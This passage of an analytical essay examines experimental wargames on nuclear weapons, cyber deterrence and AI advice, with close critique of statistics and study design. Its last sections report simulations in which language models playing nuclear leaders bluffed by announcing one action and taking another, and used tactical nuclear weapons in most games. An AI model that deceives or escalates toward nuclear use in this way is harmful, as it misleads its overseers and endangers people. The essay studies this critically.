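Players in control games used nuclear weapons at least as often as survey respondents recommended them, which suggests that responsibility didn't make players more cautious. At least 36 percent of nuclear-armed players used a nuclear weapon, counting only those who used one first, while 33 percent of respondents in the matching survey group recommended using one. Immersion might still have weakened the effect of the extra weapons.

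Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted nuclear use. A survey result is one person's advice, whereas a game goes nuclear if either of two players uses a nuclear weapon at any point. If two players acted independently and used nuclear weapons at the survey's rates, about 55 percent of control games and 87 percent of treatment games would go nuclear. This is only a rough check because real players react to each other, but it still implies a large difference between control and treatment games, which SIGNAL did not find.

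The high rate of nuclear use in the control games doesn't explain the gap between the game and survey results either. Players used nuclear weapons in 73 percent of those games, which left less room for an increase, but an effect with the survey's odds ratio would have raised the share to about 91 percent. An experiment with 425 games would very probably have detected that increase.

The options and incentives look more important. Survey respondents with tailored weapons had three nuclear options instead of one, and they could tick more than one without giving anything up. SIGNAL's players had to spend resources on each card, and since the game doesn't penalize large strikes, a player who wanted to win had little reason to prefer the smaller weapon. Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than their type, which would fit this behavior. They also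 note that both nuclear players had the same arsenal. That might explain the lack of an effect in the game, but not the disagreement with the survey, where the arsenals matched too.

Nobody can tell from these data how much immersion contributed. A proper test would keep the goals, options and costs the same and vary only whether people face the consequences of their choices.

Goldblum's summaries of the results have changed. The 2023 article concludes that the evidence gives "limited support" to the claim that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. That support comes almost entirely from the survey, because the game's main coefficient is a tenth of its standard error. In March 2025 Goldblum told the Hoover audience that the game showed no statistically significant difference, and she presented the survey's increase separately. That account is more accurate, although she later shortened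 it to "no difference", which the game's results cannot establish.

### Who should play

Reddie told Popular Science that the RAND letter's objection to amateur players was "a testable theory" and that RAND had no data to support it. SIGNAL's data offer only a weak test. Games with more players who had worked in national security were about as likely as other games to involve nuclear use, but they were more likely to include a high-yield strike. The odds of such a strike rose by about 40 percent with each of these players. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first, but that result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Reddie and Goldblum tested many characteristics in several models, so one or two of these associations could be due to chance.

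At Hoover, Goldblum said the project didn't have enough data to tell whether experts play differently. She also said the project had found no significant differences between people with and without national security experience, which is true of nuclear use in general but leaves out the high-yield result. She had noticed that students were more inclined to joke about nuking each other, while professionals tried to act as they would in a real war, but she had not measured this difference.

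Pettyjohn, who had signed the letter, agreed that the question is empirical. She said a game needs either expert players or a design that lets non-experts make informed decisions. She is not a submariner, so she said her ideas for protecting a convoy would probably fail and teach an analyst nothing about submarines. When she ran a game for members of Congress, she gave them menus of options, which limited their freedom and increased bias.

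SIGNAL arguably meets Pettyjohn's standard, since its rules are self-contained and players need no military knowledge to follow them. But understanding the game is different from weighing a nuclear strike as a head of government would. Pettyjohn usually has to script nuclear use, whereas players used nuclear weapons in nearly three quarters of SIGNAL's games without a script. This weakens Goldblum's argument that experiments need less realism. The concern about the W76-2 is that leaders who would refuse to use a high-yield weapon might use a low-yield one. Players already willing to use a high-yield weapon don't need that temptation, and SIGNAL may have had few players who would have refused.

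Goldblum also told the panel that women and self-described experts were more likely to substitute low-yield weapons for high-yield ones. The published tables don't show this. Neither characteristic is significantly associated with high-yield use, and no table reports a test of whether either group responded differently to having tailored weapons. The tables do show that women were less likely to use nuclear weapons first, with odds about 28 percent lower than men's. Goldblum may have been thinking of that result. She contrasted her finding with a survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which women were as hawkish as men, and the article contrasts its first-use result with the same survey.

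Emma Barrosa, a Stanford student on the panel, had used SIGNAL to study whether people play differently when they expect their actions to become public. For her honors thesis, she ran the online version with 18 groups. She told some that the game was classified, and she filmed others as if for a television broadcast. In her initial results, tactical nuclear use did not differ between the two settings, but players who thought the game was classified seemed less cooperative and readier to bomb someone without warning. Barrosa called the sample very small, and with so few groups, only a very large difference in nuclear use could have shown up.

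## From nuclear weapons to cyber deterrence and AI

Goldblum later took part in a second experimental wargame with Sandia National Laboratories, this time about cyberattacks. She mentioned it at the Hoover Institution in March 2025 without naming it, and said the results had not yet come out. It was almost certainly Tantalus, an online game that Sandia developed in a research project called Tracing House. *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting* (Letchford, Booth and colleagues, 2021) lists Goldblum as an external collaborator and contains the same research question she described at Hoover.

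Goldblum's role in Tracing House was smaller than in SIGNAL. Kiran Lakkaraju of Sandia led the project, while Reddie presented its research design and Joshua Letchford its game design. *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space*, a 2022 Nuclear Science & Security Consortium poster, names Goldblum as academic adviser to Gabriel Kelvin, a Berkeley student who worked on the game. She did not co-author the 2026 article that reported the game's findings.

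### The communication-capability trade-off

A country that wants to deter an attack by threatening punishment has to convince its rival that it can carry out the threat. A missile test does this, and the missiles still work afterwards. A cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that the rival doesn't know about.

Suppose Green has found a way into the software that runs Purple's power grid. If Green warns only of "consequences", Purple may not take it seriously. If Green threatens to shut down the grid, Purple knows where to look and may repair the flaw before Green can use it. Letchford and colleagues call this response muting. Purple might also copy the weapon and use it against Green, which they call mirroring. Green therefore weakens its weapon by revealing enough about it to deter Purple, a problem called the communication-capability trade-off.

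The team planned to test this by varying whether players could make cyber or conventional threats, and whether those threats were vague or specific. A vague cyber threat would mention only the player's "cyber capabilities", while a specific one might promise a ransomware attack on the opponent's economy. The researchers would then measure how often players made threats and how often the threats failed. If the trade-off affects behavior, players who can make only specific cyber threats should make fewer of them, and more of those threats should fail.

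### How Tantalus works

Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* describes the finished game. Three players lead imaginary countries and try to raise their scores in mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. A player needs three victory points to win, and a game can have several winners or none. The software randomly sets the length at between 12 and 18 rounds, so players can't save an attack for the last round, which they could do in SIGNAL.

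Each round has four phases. In the planning phase, players choose an action, such as investing in their own country, spying, or attacking with conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons. In the second phase, they make threats. In the revision phase, a player whose plan matches a threat can change the plan, and in the execution phase the game carries out everyone's final choice. The 2021 design had no nuclear weapons. It also had no chat, because players could have used it to make threats that the game didn't record.

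The Nuclear Science & Security Consortium poster also describes some rules that matter for the results. Players must spend resources to make threats, but if an opponent ignores a threat, the player who made it gets an advantage when retaliating. Cyberattacks vary more in their effects than other attacks, and the game can hide an attacker's identity for several rounds.

In their War on the Rocks article *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) describe the revision phase as the main innovation. When a real state is threatened and does nothing, nobody outside its government knows whether it had planned to attack. Tantalus records Green's plan before Purple's threat arrives, so researchers can see whether Green then drops it.

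This solution is clever, but players get to reconsider only when a threat matches their plan, so the game doesn't show how often they would have changed their minds without a threat. Some players who seem to have been deterred may just have had second thoughts. This matters less when researchers compare one kind of threat with another, since players can reconsider in both cases.

### What the players did

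Booth and Reddie report on 394 games with 1,090 players, in which cyber threats were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans. Booth and Reddie infer that players saw the two kinds of threat differently rather than doubting that an opponent could carry out a cyberattack. A simpler possible explanation is that the attacks do different amounts of damage. If nuclear attacks do the most, players had more to fear from them.

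Players who planned a cyberattack were as likely to back down after a threat as players who planned a conventional attack. Yet players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack. Booth and Reddie think these players had resigned themselves to cyberattacks, and conclude that governments may be neglecting an effective tool. But if threats still used up resources in the final game, players may have sensibly saved their threats for more damaging attacks.

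The article gives no percentages or margins of error, so readers can't judge how large these differences are or how uncertain the "just as likely" finding is. Players also chose their own attacks. Those who planned cyberattacks may have been more cautious, or in a weaker position, than those who planned conventional ones, and randomly assigning which threats were available would not correct for that.

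Booth and Reddie also don't say what happened when threats were specific, the half of the original design that tests the trade-off most directly. Their article therefore leaves open the question Goldblum raised at Hoover of whether revealing more about a cyber weapon makes it worse at deterring an attack.

### Goldblum on AI

Goldblum has published much less about AI. In their 2023 Lawfare article, Goldblum and Reddie ask whether military planners should put decision-support algorithms into nuclear command and control. They argue that assessing whether such software would make war more likely requires comparing how simulated conflicts escalate with and without it, but they don't predict the result. They also list AI among several technologies whose effects on warfare researchers have little or no data about.

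At the Hoover Institution, a student asked Goldblum which emerging technologies mattered most in wargames. She answered by discussing the cyber game. She warned that designers' guesses about a technology can affect players' decisions. Designers can make the technology behave partly at random, she said, but then they have to guess how its effects would vary. She did not mention AI, but her warning applies to it too.

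Goldblum does not appear to have published a wargame about AI, but Reddie's slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, list "human-machine play and experimentation" as a possible extension of the method. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, proposes much the same comparison as Goldblum and Reddie, with AI decision support in some games and not in others. Rautenbach worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

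### An experiment with an AI adviser

Goldblum and Reddie's method suggests how this experiment could work, although they did not design the experiment themselves. Players would lead a nuclear-armed country during a crisis in which satellites detect unusual activity at a rival's missile bases. Players in the control and treatment games would see the same satellite reports, but those in the treatment games would also see an assessment from a decision-support system, for instance that the rival will probably launch within an hour. The reports have to be identical because otherwise the experiment might measure the effect of more information instead of the software's advice.

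The designers must also decide how often the software is right. If it almost never makes a mistake, players who trust it will usually do well, and the game may make AI look safer than it is. At Hoover, Schneider described a way to avoid this problem with cyber weapons, which is to build one game world where they work perfectly, one where they don't work at all and one in between. An AI experiment could likewise give one group software that is right nine times in ten and another group software that is right only six times in ten. Both groups should hear the same description of the software, since real officials wouldn't know its true accuracy in a nuclear crisis.

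The main outcome would be the first use of a nuclear weapon, because later strikes may just be retaliation. Researchers should also separately analyze the games in which the software raises a false alarm, where automation bias would do the most harm. They could borrow from Tantalus and have players choose an action before seeing the software's advice, then let them revise their choice. If the control group could also revise, the comparison would show how many players changed their minds because of the software.

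This experiment would need a lot of games. Suppose players use nuclear weapons in 60 percent of control games, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 70 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of games needed in each condition is roughly

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The answer is about 356 games per condition, or 712 for one control group and one treatment group. With three players per game, the researchers would have to fill 2,136 places. Testing a second level of accuracy would add another treatment group and bring the total to 1,068 games.

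With 425 games, SIGNAL would have had only about a 58 percent chance of detecting the same rise. Detecting a smaller rise, such as from 60 to 65 percent, would take many more games, about 1,470 per condition.

Recruiting experts probably wouldn't make a difference between conditions easier to detect, even if they used nuclear weapons far less often. Detecting an increase in nuclear use from 5 to 10 percent of games would take about 435 games per condition, all with experienced players.

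### Experiments with people

The closest large experiment with people concerned cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analyzed 115 teams with 580 players in the International Crisis War Game. By random assignment, each team learned whether it had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In the more intense of two scenarios, 21 percent of teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of teams with both the cyber weapon and the vulnerability. No team without the cyber weapon did.

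Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of them, but only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than they thought realistic, so that a finding of no effect would be more convincing, and the handout told players it had "a high probability of success". Players who trusted the weapon were therefore partly believing what the designers had told them, which is the difficulty Goldblum described.

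Some teams with a vulnerable command system responded by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. The game had no AI adviser, but its results suggest that leaders might hand decisions to machines because they fear losing control of their weapons, even if they don't especially trust the machines' judgment.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, tested how knowing a rival's AI capabilities affects players. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games played in 2023 by 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience. One group knew how capable the rival's AI was and the other didn't. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, the group that didn't know responded with stronger conventional attacks.

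CSIS presents some of these results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But the experiment had 29 players, so it could easily have missed a substantial effect. It also had no condition in which the rival lacked AI, and the players received no advice from an AI.

### Models playing against models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used no human players. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff.

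News coverage often blurred the difference between threatening a nuclear strike and launching one. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95 percent figure for threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that nuclear signalling by at least one side and tactical nuclear use each occurred in 95 percent of games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Payne calls actual strategic nuclear attacks "rare". The simulation also occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, so the models did not choose every escalation.

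These games can suggest what kind of advice a model might give, although a model may behave differently when it advises a national leader than when it plays one. They can't show whether a person would take the advice. An official might ignore an aggressive recommendation, or accept a mistaken warning from a system that never recommends an attack. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving chatbots control of missile silos, but that chatbots already advise human strategists.

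People's opinion of advice is a poor guide to whether they will follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and the rest didn't discuss it. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what they did with the money. Donating to charity is too different from launching a nuclear strike for the result to predict how leaders would behave, but it shows why researchers should measure decisions as well as trust.

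In November 2025, NATO defense attachés played an Arctic crisis game against an AI adversary, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). The organizers wanted to test whether the AI could convincingly play a state, not to test its advice.

Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat games between language models as a substitute for human wargames, because such games produce data about the models, whereas wargames exist to study human judgment. They suggest that the models are aggressive because the texts they learn from contain relatively little about backing down or accepting defeat. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and to deter others, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie would rather use AI to write scenarios, help players think through an opponent's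 responses and analyze the records afterwards. Goldblum did not co-write this article, and its views are not necessarily hers.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Livermore, suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the games' objectives may be responsible instead. They had AI players control two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The countries avoided war when the players set their own goals, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

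Their idea also matters for games with human players. SIGNAL gave all players fixed goals and a reason to compete, which may help explain why they used nuclear weapons so often even without tailored ones. An experiment on AI advice would have to keep the players' goals the same in every condition, and ideally repeat the comparison with less competitive goals.

League and Dawson propose three studies. The first would run one model a few hundred times in a single scenario, varying whether it has an assigned goal and whether it chooses moves from a menu. The second would investigate when models repeat history instead of reasoning about the scenario. In League and Dawson's own Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. The third would check whether the findings hold for other models, since repeated runs of one model could all share the same bias.

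Unlike Panda and Reddie, they want to use wargames to study machine decisions as well as human ones, and they expect future decision-makers to be teams of people and AI. They say researchers will need to know both what an AI recommends and whether the team acts on it. Their three studies address only the first question because none includes human players.
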